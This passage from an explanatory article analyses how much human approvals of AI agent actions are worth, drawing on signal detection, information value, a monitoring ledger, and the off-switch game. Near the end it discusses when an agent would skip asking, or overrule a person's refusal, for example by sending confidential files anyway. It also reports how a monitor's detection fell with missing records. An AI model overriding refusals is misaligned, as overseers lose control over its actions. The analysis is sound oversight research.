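The ledger did not seem to help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain too much, though 30 requests are too few to be sure.

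The differences in d′ are also uncertain. Even if we treat all decisions as independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the conventional prompt and the ledger runs from about 0 to 1.1. The true interval is wider because each volunteer made 12 decisions.

Calculating d′ for each volunteer would not work well with only six harmful requests each. Anyone who refused all six would have an infinite z(h). Peh and colleagues describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. But even with this correction, one more or one fewer refusal would change a volunteer's d′ a lot.

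Combining people's decisions also makes them look less discriminating if their thresholds differ. For example, two reviewers might both have a d′ of 2, but one is lenient, catching 50% of harmful actions and refusing 2% of acceptable ones, and the other is strict, catching 98% and refusing 50%. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. The volunteers who saw the conventional prompt may therefore have been better at telling harmful actions from acceptable ones than their combined d′ of 1.26 suggests.

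The experiment also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In practice, monitoring software has to trace where each file came from and work out what the action would do. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 240 scripted cases, where it raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 acceptable actions. By the same calculation as for the volunteers, its alerts carried about 0.62 bits each, twice as much as the answers of people who used the ledger, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the cases were different. When some of the monitor's records were missing, its detection rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when a statement on the screen is wrong.

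### When harmful requests are rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which is probably far more than most users see. If only 1% were harmful, and people still caught the same share of harmful requests and wrongly refused the same share of harmless ones, an answer to the conventional prompt would carry about 0.007 bits instead of 0.13. An answer from a ledger user would carry about 0.014 bits instead of 0.30.

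Most of this drop occurs because there is so little uncertainty to remove when only 1% of requests are harmful. The conventional-prompt answers removed 13% of the uncertainty when half of the requests were harmful, and would still remove 8% at a 1% base rate. A refusal would raise the probability that an action was harmful from 1% to about 5%, and an approval would lower it to 0.6%.

But h and f may change when harm is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that there was none, but their d′ showed no consistent change. If reviewers of agents respond the same way, both h and f will fall.

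For example, the conventional-prompt group could keep its d′ of 1.26 but approve more readily, so that it approved 97% of requests. It would then catch only about 25% of harmful actions instead of 45%, and wrongly refuse 2.8% of acceptable ones instead of 8.3%. Each answer would provide about 0.005 bits of information about the action, less than a thirtieth of the 0.19-bit maximum at a 97% approval rate.

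The size of the shift could be quite different when people read commands instead of searching images. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and users who approve an agent's actions often don't find out.

### Why a few bits can be worth a lot

Bits measure how much an answer changes the probabilities, regardless of the stakes. As Benish points out, learning that a patient with an even chance of survival has died provides the same 1 bit as learning that a fair coin landed heads.

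The number of bits is still useful when nobody knows how much harm the mistakes would do. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, Good and Card proposed mutual information in 1971 as one possible substitute for the value of a medical test, because that value is hard to estimate. A company could likewise use bits to compare two approval screens before it has estimated the harm from errors.

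Once the consequences of a wrong decision are known, they matter more than the number of bits an approval provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of information equals the mutual information when the loss is logarithmic, meaning that the penalty for a bad forecast depends on how surprising the outcome is to the forecaster. Losing a customer database harms a company in ways that this measure of surprise doesn't capture.

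Suppose one request in 10,000 would destroy that database, and a reviewer refuses every such request and nothing else. Her answers provide about 0.0015 bits each, less than a quarter of what the conventional-prompt group would provide at a 1% base rate, but she prevents all of these losses.

The same number of bits can also be worth very different amounts of money. The refund clerk's answers carried about 0.007 bits each. When a bad claim cost the shop $100, the answers were worth nothing to it. When a bad claim cost $1,000, they were worth about $4 each compared with paying every claim.

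## Does the reviewer know anything the agent does not?

The refund clerk's answers carried about 0.007 bits each, but the agent's fraud score had already provided nearly all of that information. If we measure her answers separately for claims with high and low scores and average over all 1,000 claims, only about 0.00003 bits per answer remain, less than half a percent of the original figure.

This remainder is her residual information. If Y is whether the action was acceptable, Ŷ is the reviewer's answer and X is whatever the agent already had, then

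residual information = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Ŷ)

The first term is the average uncertainty about the action once we know X, and the second is the average uncertainty once we also know the answer. A reviewer can be right 99% of the time and still have no residual information if everything she relies on is already in X.

But a weak reviewer can add a lot. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83% if the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently. If harmful actions are about as rare, a reviewer's suspicion may be weak evidence by itself but strong evidence when an automated reviewer that used different information also flags the action.

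### What a person may know

Most obviously, a user knows what she wants, which she has rarely written down in full. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this formally. The human and the AI both see the situation, but only the human knows the parameter that determines how good each outcome is, and the AI has private information of its own. If the AI acts without asking, it learns nothing about that parameter from the human's willingness to step in.

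People also have private knowledge of what is authorized. A manager may have agreed to a payment in a conversation that left no record, or a customer may have withdrawn permission to share a file. Other private knowledge is about an action's context and consequences. An engineer may remember that a seemingly idle server runs payroll at the end of the month, and a researcher may know that the folder an agent wants to delete holds the only copy of her data.

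The agent may be able to learn any of this too. If it can read the user's email and calendar, it may find the manager's agreement there, and the reviewer's answer to an approval request about the payment then adds less information.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary is much worse off. Unless she has other knowledge of the action, her answer can't contain any information about it that the summary left out. In the invoice example, she can't tell from a summary that mentions a file and an approved recipient that the file contains forbidden rows. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed their ledger to take its facts from a record of the agent's tool calls and never from the agent's account of them.

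The volunteers in the experiment also knew less than a real user would, because they were unfamiliar with the task and the conventional prompt did not show them the user's original restriction. A user who had written "summary totals only" that morning might have done better, though she still wouldn't have known where the file came from.

Whether a reviewer adds anything also depends on what X includes. The invoice agent had read the restriction and copied the forbidden rows itself, so everything needed to refuse was already in its history. A stranger who reads the log and refuses adds no information if X is that whole history, but she adds a lot if X is only the agent's conclusion that the action was fine, because she read the same evidence better. Another model could also read the log, so this kind of contribution is easier to automate than knowledge that exists only in someone's head.

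### The swapping test

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can detect private knowledge without anyone having to say what it is. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data may lead us to reject, is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This means that once we know X, the expert's judgement Ŷ tells us nothing more about the outcome Y. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded information X is identical, or as close as possible.
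2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs. This is the loss.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two judgements while leaving the outcomes where they are. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. Work out how often the swapped data contain fewer errors than the real data, breaking ties at random. If this hardly ever happens, reject the null hypothesis.

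If an expert relies only on X, it is a matter of chance which of two cases with the same X received which judgement, so swapping the judgements should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If swapping nearly always reduces accuracy, the expert must have been using information outside X to tell the cases apart.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. X was the nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, that make up a standard risk score. Ŷ was the doctor's decision to admit the patient or send them home. Y was whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or had to return within 30 days of being sent home.

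| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Rule: admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors knew something that was missing from the nine facts, even though a simple rule based on those facts was more accurate than they were. That rule, the first in the table, sends home more of the patients who don't need a bed and misses hardly any more of those who do, so a hospital going by the table alone might replace the doctors with it. But the swapping test compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, and swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. In the other 956, both patients had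 the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap made no difference. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand attempts.

Alur and colleagues suggest it could have been whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include this information and the patient's record may not either, but a doctor can ask.

The decision to admit a patient may itself explain some of the result, because only admitted patients can receive urgent treatment in the hospital, which counts as one of the bad outcomes. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and because patients wrongly sent home tend to come back. It is also easy to know something that nine facts leave out. An agent may have a user's whole conversation and all her files, which leaves her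 much less to add.

Access to extra information doesn't guarantee that people use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so an average over all reviewers can hide a few who are worth asking.

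### Putting a value on the extra information

The swapping test shows whether private knowledge exists, but not how much it could improve decisions. For that, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define agent-complementary information value, or ACIV:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

R is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurs with each combination of signals and always chooses the best action. D is the set of decisions or predictions we already have, and V is the new signal. For an approval, D could be an automated reviewer's risk scores and V could be the person's answers.

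To estimate ACIV from data, we train one model to predict outcomes from D alone and another to predict them from D and V. For each case, we use each model's predictions to choose the action that looks best. The estimate is the difference between the average payoffs that the two sets of actions would have produced, preferably on cases that neither model saw in training.

The refund clerk's ACIV is zero at both prices considered so far. When a bad claim costs $1,000, for example, an ideal decision-maker who knows the fraud score refuses all 130 high-score claims, and would still refuse them all after seeing the clerk's answers. Her answers have value only if a bad claim costs between $198 and $250, and then at most about 4 cents per claim.

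Guo and colleagues tested the measure in an experiment with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI model's predictions. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could make little use of them. One AI model used all six facts, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-fact model's ACIV was 1.8 times that of the four-fact model.

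People's errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the six-fact model and by 6.0 with the other. When the screen also highlighted the facts from which the model had learned something that people tended to miss, errors fell by 6.9 and 5.3 points. ACIV therefore identified the more helpful of two equally accurate models, but people gained little from the difference until they could see where the new information was. The researchers built the information gap into the task, so the experiment doesn't measure how large such gaps are in practice.

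In this experiment the AI advised people, whereas in an approval a person checks the AI. The formula can also measure what a person adds to an AI. Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five AI models that read the same chest X-rays, and found that the reports and each model added value beyond the other.

### Counting the same evidence twice

ACIV describes an ideal decision-maker, but people often combine evidence badly. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, people tried to spot faked videos. An AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and unaided people's judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions before giving a final answer, their answers contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

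Amin and colleagues offer a theory of one way this happens. In their model, a human and an AI each draw on some of the clues available in the world. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has:

λ = (clues that both have) / (clues that the AI has)

An ideal reasoner would give each clue its proper weight however many sources it came from, so it could never do worse by listening to the AI. The human in Amin and colleagues' model instead treats the AI's advice as wholly independent evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect, and so double-counts the clues they both have.

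When λ, the share of the AI's clues that the human also has, is below half, advice always helps the human. When λ is above half, advice from a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, because the harm from counting the shared clues twice outweighs the benefit of the few new ones. Suppose that λ is 60% and that the human's own evidence is as precise as what everybody knew beforehand. Advice then makes the human's decisions worse if the AI's evidence is less than 0.4 times as precise as the human's. If it is between 0.4 and about 1.2 times as precise, the human with advice outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Above that, the AI alone does best. When λ is above 75%, the human with advice never outperforms both.

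These thresholds come from a mathematical model with bell-curve errors, and researchers have not yet measured λ in real work. The model also describes an AI that advises a person, so the numbers do not carry over to approvals. But the same mistake could easily occur with approvals. An agent may explain that a command is safe because the folder contains only temporary files, and the user may see that the folder is named "temp" and feel she has confirmed it. If the agent also relied on the name, there is only one piece of evidence. A company makes the same error when it treats the agent's judgement and the user's approval as two separate safety checks.

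The model also suggests that approvals add less information as agents improve. Amin and colleagues show that λ stays roughly constant as an AI collects more clues from the same sources, because new and shared clues turn up in steady proportions. But how much an approval adds depends on the share of the human's clues that the AI lacks, and this share shrinks as the AI collects more. Eventually, the reviewer's only private clues are those the AI cannot reach, such as an unrecorded conversation.

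### Nobody sees what a refused action would have done

All of these methods require a known outcome, and refused actions usually don't have one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting for a company that made small loans. Repayment records existed only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved. It was therefore easy to check an AI system when it refused a loan that the officer had approved, but when it would have made a loan that the officer refused, nobody could tell whether the borrower would have repaid.

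An agent is in that second position whenever a person refuses an action, because the agent had proposed it. If a user refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, and 5 of the 970 approved actions turn out to be harmful, she could have caught anywhere from 0% to 86% of the harmful actions, depending on how many of the 30 were harmful.

Refused requests may differ from approved ones that looked similar, so it is risky to assume that they would have turned out the same way. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants alone misrepresent how accurate the algorithms are for everyone who applies. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse when the decision-maker saw things that the data do not include. The assumption is therefore safest when the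 reviewer has no private knowledge, but her answers would be valuable in the cases where she has some, and there the assumption fails.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly avoid the difficulty by giving people AI recommendations in randomly chosen cases. D'Amour explains that this shows how much the recommendations change the quality of human decisions, but still gives only a range for how the humans compare with an AI acting alone. Unlike a lender, a company using software agents can often test what it refused by running the command in an isolated copy of the system, though this doesn't work for an email to a customer.

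### Advisers whose advice predicted grades

Even complete data can mislead when the human's decision affects the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swapping test to student advisers at Georgia State University, who worked with software that flagged students at risk of dropping out. X was what the university knew about each student at enrolment, apart from race and ethnicity. In place of a prediction, Ŷ was whether the adviser took a certain action, such as recommending a schedule of courses. Y was whether the student got high grades that term or enrolled for the next.

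Of 20 kinds of action, five were related to the outcomes in ways that X couldn't explain. These five made up 67% of everything the advisers did, and Schechtman and colleagues call them "potentially" expert. They call an action truly expert only if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the software didn't know, and it helps more because of that choice. If an action meets these conditions, the test should find a relationship, given enough data and unless effects happen to cancel out exactly. But finding a relationship doesn't show that the conditions hold, and no analysis of X, the actions and the outcomes alone can show it. Schechtman and colleagues prove this by constructing two causal models that produce identical data, although the advisers are experts in only one of them.

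Some of their results may be false positives. Students whose adviser recommended a schedule were more likely to enrol for the next term, but students who plan to come back are also more likely to ask for one. Three of the five actions were associated with worse outcomes. The advice may have done harm, or the advisers may have noticed which students were in trouble and tried to help them. The researchers also read the advisers' notes, which mentioned personal circumstances, career plans and money problems that the software could not have had data on.

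The outcome Y should be whether the action was acceptable when the agent proposed it, not whether damage occurred. Refused actions never cause damage, so the reviewer's answer would be related to damage even if the reviewer refused at random.

### Running the test on an approval log

A company that wanted to apply the swapping test to its own agent would need to record three things for each request:

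| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| X, what the agent had | The user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps, the exact tool call and any automated risk score, all saved before the person answers |
| Ŷ, the reviewer's answer | Allow or refuse, who answered and what the screen showed them |
| Y, the outcome | Whether the action was acceptable, as judged by somebody who doesn't know the answer |

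A risk score is particularly useful. The agent proposed every action in the log, so its proposals alone do not separate good requests from bad. No two requests will have the same full history, so the company cannot pair them on it exactly. Alur and colleagues warn that their method works poorly with many variables, but they also point out that X can be a single algorithm's prediction. The company could therefore pair requests of the same type with nearly the same risk score. Alternatively, it could train two models to predict Y, one with the reviewer's answers and one without, and see which predicts better on new requests.

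Y, whether the action is acceptable, is the hardest part to determine. Outside experts can judge whether a command would delete the wrong files, but they may not know what the user intended. If the user is asked afterwards, she may defend the answer she gave. It would be better to have her write down her goals and limits before the task starts, or to ask a colleague with the same authority. The test doesn't apply when the request is really for consent, because the user's refusal itself makes the action unacceptable. With planted tests, the company knows Y in advance and can also count how many both the person and an automated reviewer catch.

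The log also has to be large. Schechtman and colleagues note that the test works poorly for rare actions, because most matched pairs received the same treatment. Refusals are rare. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that users refuse half of those and 2.5% of the rest. If X doesn't help predict which requests are harmful, only about 10 of every 1,000 pairs will differ in both answer and outcome. Nearly all of the 10 should be pairs in which users refused the harmful request and approved the harmless one. That would be convincing, but a few wrong labels could spoil the result. If a log gives no clear result, it may be too small.

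A positive result would show that reviewers' answers contain information about which actions are acceptable that X lacks. If X is a risk score, that information could be reviewers' private knowledge, or it could be something in the agent's history that a better automated reviewer would find. Repeating the test with a stronger model's score would help to tell these apart. A positive result would not show that the answers are worth acting on, because information that never changes which action is best has no value for the decision (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026, *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*).

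## When is an approval worth its cost?

To decide whether a reviewer's answer is worth paying for, a company can use a method that Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, published in 1966. His paper *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint, compares two expected payoffs:

value of information = best expected payoff with the signal − best expected payoff without it

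In both cases the decision-maker picks the action that looks best given what she knows. The payoff with the signal is an average over the signal's possible values, because she hasn't seen the signal when she decides whether it is worth getting.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and there is a 10% chance that somebody still needs it. Deleting a needed folder costs $100, and keeping an unneeded one costs $50. A colleague refuses a fifth of such requests. The chance that somebody needs the folder is 30% when she refuses and 5% when she approves.

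| | Chance that somebody needs it | Expected loss from deleting | Expected loss from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 10% | $10 | $45 |
| After a yes | 5% | $5 | $47.50 |
| After a no | 30% | $30 | $35 |

Deleting the folder is the cheaper choice in every row, so the colleague's answer is worth nothing, even though a no triples the probability of a mistake. If deleting a needed folder cost $200 instead, the expected loss from deleting after a no would be $60, and keeping the folder would be cheaper. Each no would then save $25. She says no a fifth of the time, so asking her would be worth $5 per request.

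Howard's example is a company that bids for a contract without knowing its costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With his figures, the best bid earns an average profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs first would add only 1/96 to the company's average profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The difference is this large, even though the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, because knowing the lowest rival bid lets the company win the contract by bidding just below it, and knowing its costs does not.

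Howard also used the value of perfect information as an upper limit on the value of any real source. In the $200 version of the folder example, a colleague who never made mistakes would save $20 per request, so reviewing those requests can't be worth more than $20 each.

### Boundary regret

Shah and colleagues calculate the same value case by case. They measure how much a company would lose if it heard the reviewer's answer but still took the action it would have chosen without her. They call this loss "boundary regret" because it is positive only when the answer moves the probability past the point where a different action becomes best. In the folder example, if a wrong deletion costs $100, that boundary is a 33% chance that somebody needs the folder, and if it costs $200, the boundary is 20%. A no from the reviewer raises the chance to 30%, so it changes the best action only when a wrong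 deletion costs $200.

Let b be the belief before the answer and b′ the belief after it. R(a, b) is the expected payoff of action a under belief b, and V(b) is the payoff of the best action under that belief. If a is the action that was best before the answer, then

boundary regret = V(b′) − R(a, b′)

At $200, boundary regret is $25 after a no and zero after a yes, which averages $5 per request. This equals the value of information, and Shah and colleagues prove that it always does when there is a finite set of actions. The proof has three steps:

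1. The beliefs that an answer might produce must average out to the belief before it. Here, 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 10%.
2. The expected payoff of a fixed action is a weighted average over the possible outcomes, with the probabilities as weights. R(a, b′) therefore averages out to R(a, b), which equals V(b) because a was the best action under b.
3. The value of information is the average of V(b′) minus V(b). Replacing V(b) with the average of R(a, b′) gives the average boundary regret.

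The paper acknowledges that the identity is a form of an older result in decision theory. But companies can use it to find the individual requests on which a person's answer could matter, which they can't do with the swapping test.

The calculation needs accurate probabilities, because a badly calibrated risk score could make a useless review look worthwhile. In simulations, Shah and colleagues' method correctly assigned zero value to a reviewer whose answers greatly improved predictions but could never change the best action. They then distorted the estimated probabilities by multiplying or dividing the odds by about 2.7. Depending on which estimate they distorted, the method assigned a positive value to none of the cases where review was worthless, or to 23–51% of them.

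### When radiologists' knowledge changes the decision

Shah and colleagues tested whether informative reviewers are also valuable, using a neural network that reads chest X-rays and five radiologists who had read the same 500 images. Each radiologist had checked for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, giving 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. For each pair, they treated the majority verdict of the other four radiologists as the truth. They measured how much the radiologist's verdict improved the network's prediction for each image, and how much boundary regret that verdict produced.

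They repeated the comparison with the same network, readers and images under three reward schemes. The schemes differed only in the relative penalties for the two kinds of mistake.

| Which mistake is worse | Probability above which to assume disease | Average correlation between predictive gain and boundary regret | Pairs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 |
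| Missed disease, five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.05 | 15 of 25 |
| False alarm, five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.11 | 0 of 7 |

When false alarms and misses were equally bad, the radiologists who added information usually also improved decisions. When false alarms were five times as bad as misses, the network's probabilities were rarely near the 5/6 boundary, and a radiologist's verdict hardly ever moved them across it. In 18 of the 25 pairs, no verdict did. Even among the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the network disagreed most, 97% had no boundary regret, compared with 11% when the two mistakes were equally bad.

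The −0.11 therefore rests on only seven pairs and is weak evidence that informative readers are less valuable. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with six versions of the network and eight radiologists, 240 pairs in all. The correlations were +0.47, +0.20 and −0.06, so the result for missed disease changed sign. It seems safe to conclude that the link between information and value depends on the costs, but not that it reverses. Using other radiologists' verdicts as the truth may also overstate the readers' performance, because a reader who shares her colleagues' mistakes is scored as correct when she makes them.

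The researchers then asked which X-rays a radiologist should review if there is time for only some of them. One method ranked the images by expected boundary regret, which requires predicting what the radiologist might say. A simpler method chose the images whose probabilities were closest to the boundary. A third chose the images where the radiologist would probably add the most information, regardless of how bad each kind of mistake would be. The table gives the extra reward per 1,000 images when radiologists reviewed a tenth of them. A correct decision earns one point, or five if the corresponding mistake is five times as bad.

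| How to choose the images | Equal costs | Missed disease worse | False alarm worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 88 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Closeness to the boundary | 74 | 97 | 3.1 |
| Expected information from the reader | 46 | 61 | 0 |
| At random | 39 | 53 | 0.7 |

Choosing by expected information was only slightly better than choosing at random. Closeness to the boundary did nearly as well as boundary regret and needs only a risk score and an estimate of how bad each kind of mistake is, so a company might reasonably start with that. The estimate does need to be right, however. When Shah and colleagues ranked images as if the two mistakes were equally bad, although missing disease was five times as bad, they chose entirely different images from those the correct ratio would have selected, for review budgets of up to 20%.

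### When the software obeys the answer

The value of information can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. But software that asks for approval normally does whatever the person answers, so a refusal blocks the action. This can do more harm than good even if asking takes no time or money. For example, when a bad refund claim costs $100, the clerk's answers have no value as information, but a shop that obeys them loses $490 more than one that pays every claim.

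Compared with allowing everything, a veto changes what happens only when the reviewer refuses. With probability p·h, she refuses a harmful action and averts a loss L. With probability (1 − p)·f, she refuses an acceptable action, which costs B. Every request also costs c, the price of asking. The veto's value per request is therefore

value = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

L is only the loss that the refusal actually averts, which may be less than the full damage.

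Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's trial. The other figures are invented: she wrongly refuses 2% of acceptable actions, each wrong refusal costs $2, and asking costs 10 cents. If a harmful action costs $5,000, the approval step is worth

0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000 − 0.999 × 0.02 × $2 − $0.10 = $0.54

per request. If a harmful action costs $500, the result is −$0.07, or a loss of about $72 per 1,000 requests. The break-even point is about $1,030. At $500, she would have to catch 28% of harmful actions, about twice as many, for the step to pay for itself.

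However, the formula compares asking only with allowing everything, and a company could also block this kind of action altogether:

| Loss from a harmful action | Allow everything | Ask and obey | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | −$0.07 | −$1.50 |
| $1,500 | $0 | +$0.06 | −$0.50 |
| $5,000 | $0 | +$0.54 | +$3.00 |

If a harmful action costs $5,000, asking is better than allowing everything but much worse than refusing everything. An action the reviewer has approved still has a 0.09% chance of being harmful, for an expected loss of about $4.41, while refusing it would cost only about $2. With these figures, asking is the best policy only when a harmful action costs between about $1,030 and $2,150.

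A complete ban may cost more than this estimate. One wrong refusal might cost $2 because the agent soon finds another way to do the job, but an agent that can't run any commands may never finish. If a ban raised the average cost of refusing a harmless action above about $4.46, asking for approval would again be the better policy at $5,000.

If a ban really does cost just $2 per harmless request, there is a limit on what the reviewer's answers can be worth, however serious the harm:

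most an answer can be worth = (1 − p)·B·(h − f)

This comes to 23 cents. An approval is worth less when L is small, because there is little loss to avert, and when L is large, because the company should refuse everything anyway. Its value peaks when L is about $2,000, where allowing everything and refusing everything cost the same. The limit is zero when h equals f, which is the case for somebody who refuses at random.

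Doctors evaluate diagnostic tests in much the same way. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives a formula from Peirce that adds up the profit from true positives, subtracts the loss from false positives and divides by the number of cases. If a refusal counts as a positive, this is the veto formula without the cost of asking. The profit and loss are usually impossible to measure, so doctors often use a version called net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* explains. In the notation used here, it is

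net benefit = p·h − (1 − p)·f·(B/L)

This requires only a judgment of how bad a harmful action is relative to a wrong refusal. A manager who can't put a number on the harm from a leaked file may still be able to say how many wrong refusals she would accept to prevent one leak. For the reviewer in the example, net benefit is positive only if a harmful action is at least 147 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

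### What asking costs

If a person's time costs $100 an hour, ten cents pays for 3.6 seconds of it, and even the 23-cent limit pays for only about eight. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer the conventional prompt, which would cost 45 cents. They also caught far more than 13.6% of harmful actions, so with the same p and B their answers could be worth up to 73 cents. Answers from volunteers who used the ledger would cost 92 cents and could be worth up to $1.23. On these figures, careful review can pay for itself, though only just. The volunteers might also have been less accurate if harmful requests had been as rare as one in 1,000.

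The agent may also have to wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. Asking incurs a fee, and each period of waiting adds to the cost. If the person is available in each period with probability a, the expected wait is 1/a periods. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed. The agent should keep searching while it waits, as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the fee and waiting cost that success would avoid, is at least the cost of another search.

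In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this kind of calculation into agents, which compared the expected benefit of a question with the effort it would demand of the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. Its advantage reached 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort. The questions were about what the user wanted, not requests to approve an action.

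### Why an agent might want to ask

An agent that calculates the value of asking may also conclude that it should not ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an agent that tries to serve a person's goals would let her stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

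- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields zero.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields zero.

A rational human allows the action only when U, its value to her, is positive. Suppose the robot believes the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot waits, the human stops the action when it is bad, so the expected payoff is 9. The difference of 5 is the value of the information in her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

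The result changes when the human makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e. This is better than acting at once only if e is below about 36%. The more confident an agent is that its action is good, the more accurate the reviewer has to be for waiting to be better. If the robot thought the action had only a 1% chance of being bad, she would have to be wrong less than 4.8% of the time. Both thresholds come from the veto formula when asking is free, L = 50 and B = 10.

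Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her answers follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions had nothing to do with that value. As an example of when waiting is a mistake, the paper describes a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't tell when something is wrong, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

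The paper assumes that a fallible human makes mistakes less often as the stakes rise. That may be too optimistic for approvals, since a reviewer who can't see why a command is dangerous won't judge it better just because it is more dangerous.

Making the agent less certain would increase its incentive to ask, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot still needs some uncertainty to defer to a human whose rationality is limited.

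### Should an agent be able to overrule a refusal?

If an agent could treat a refusal as evidence instead of an order, it could ignore refusals that are probably mistakes, and a veto could not have negative value. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a result of this kind. A robot that infers what a person wants from her orders, and then acts on its best estimate, does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. The two do equally well only if she never makes mistakes.

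But the proof assumes the robot has a correct model of the person, and Milli and colleagues warn that a real robot almost certainly won't. If its model leaves out something she cares about, the robot will obey less than it should and may do worse than if it had followed orders. For example, an agent that doesn't know some files are confidential might treat a person's refusal to let it send them as a mistake and send them anyway.

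The formula depends on estimates of p and L. If those come from the agent's own assessment of risk, they will be wrong when the agent has misunderstood the situation. This is a good reason to keep the veto even when the formula gives it a slightly negative value, accepting some expected loss from wrong refusals in exchange for protection against such errors. The veto still gives little protection if the reviewer approves nearly all harmful actions.

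### When both sides know something

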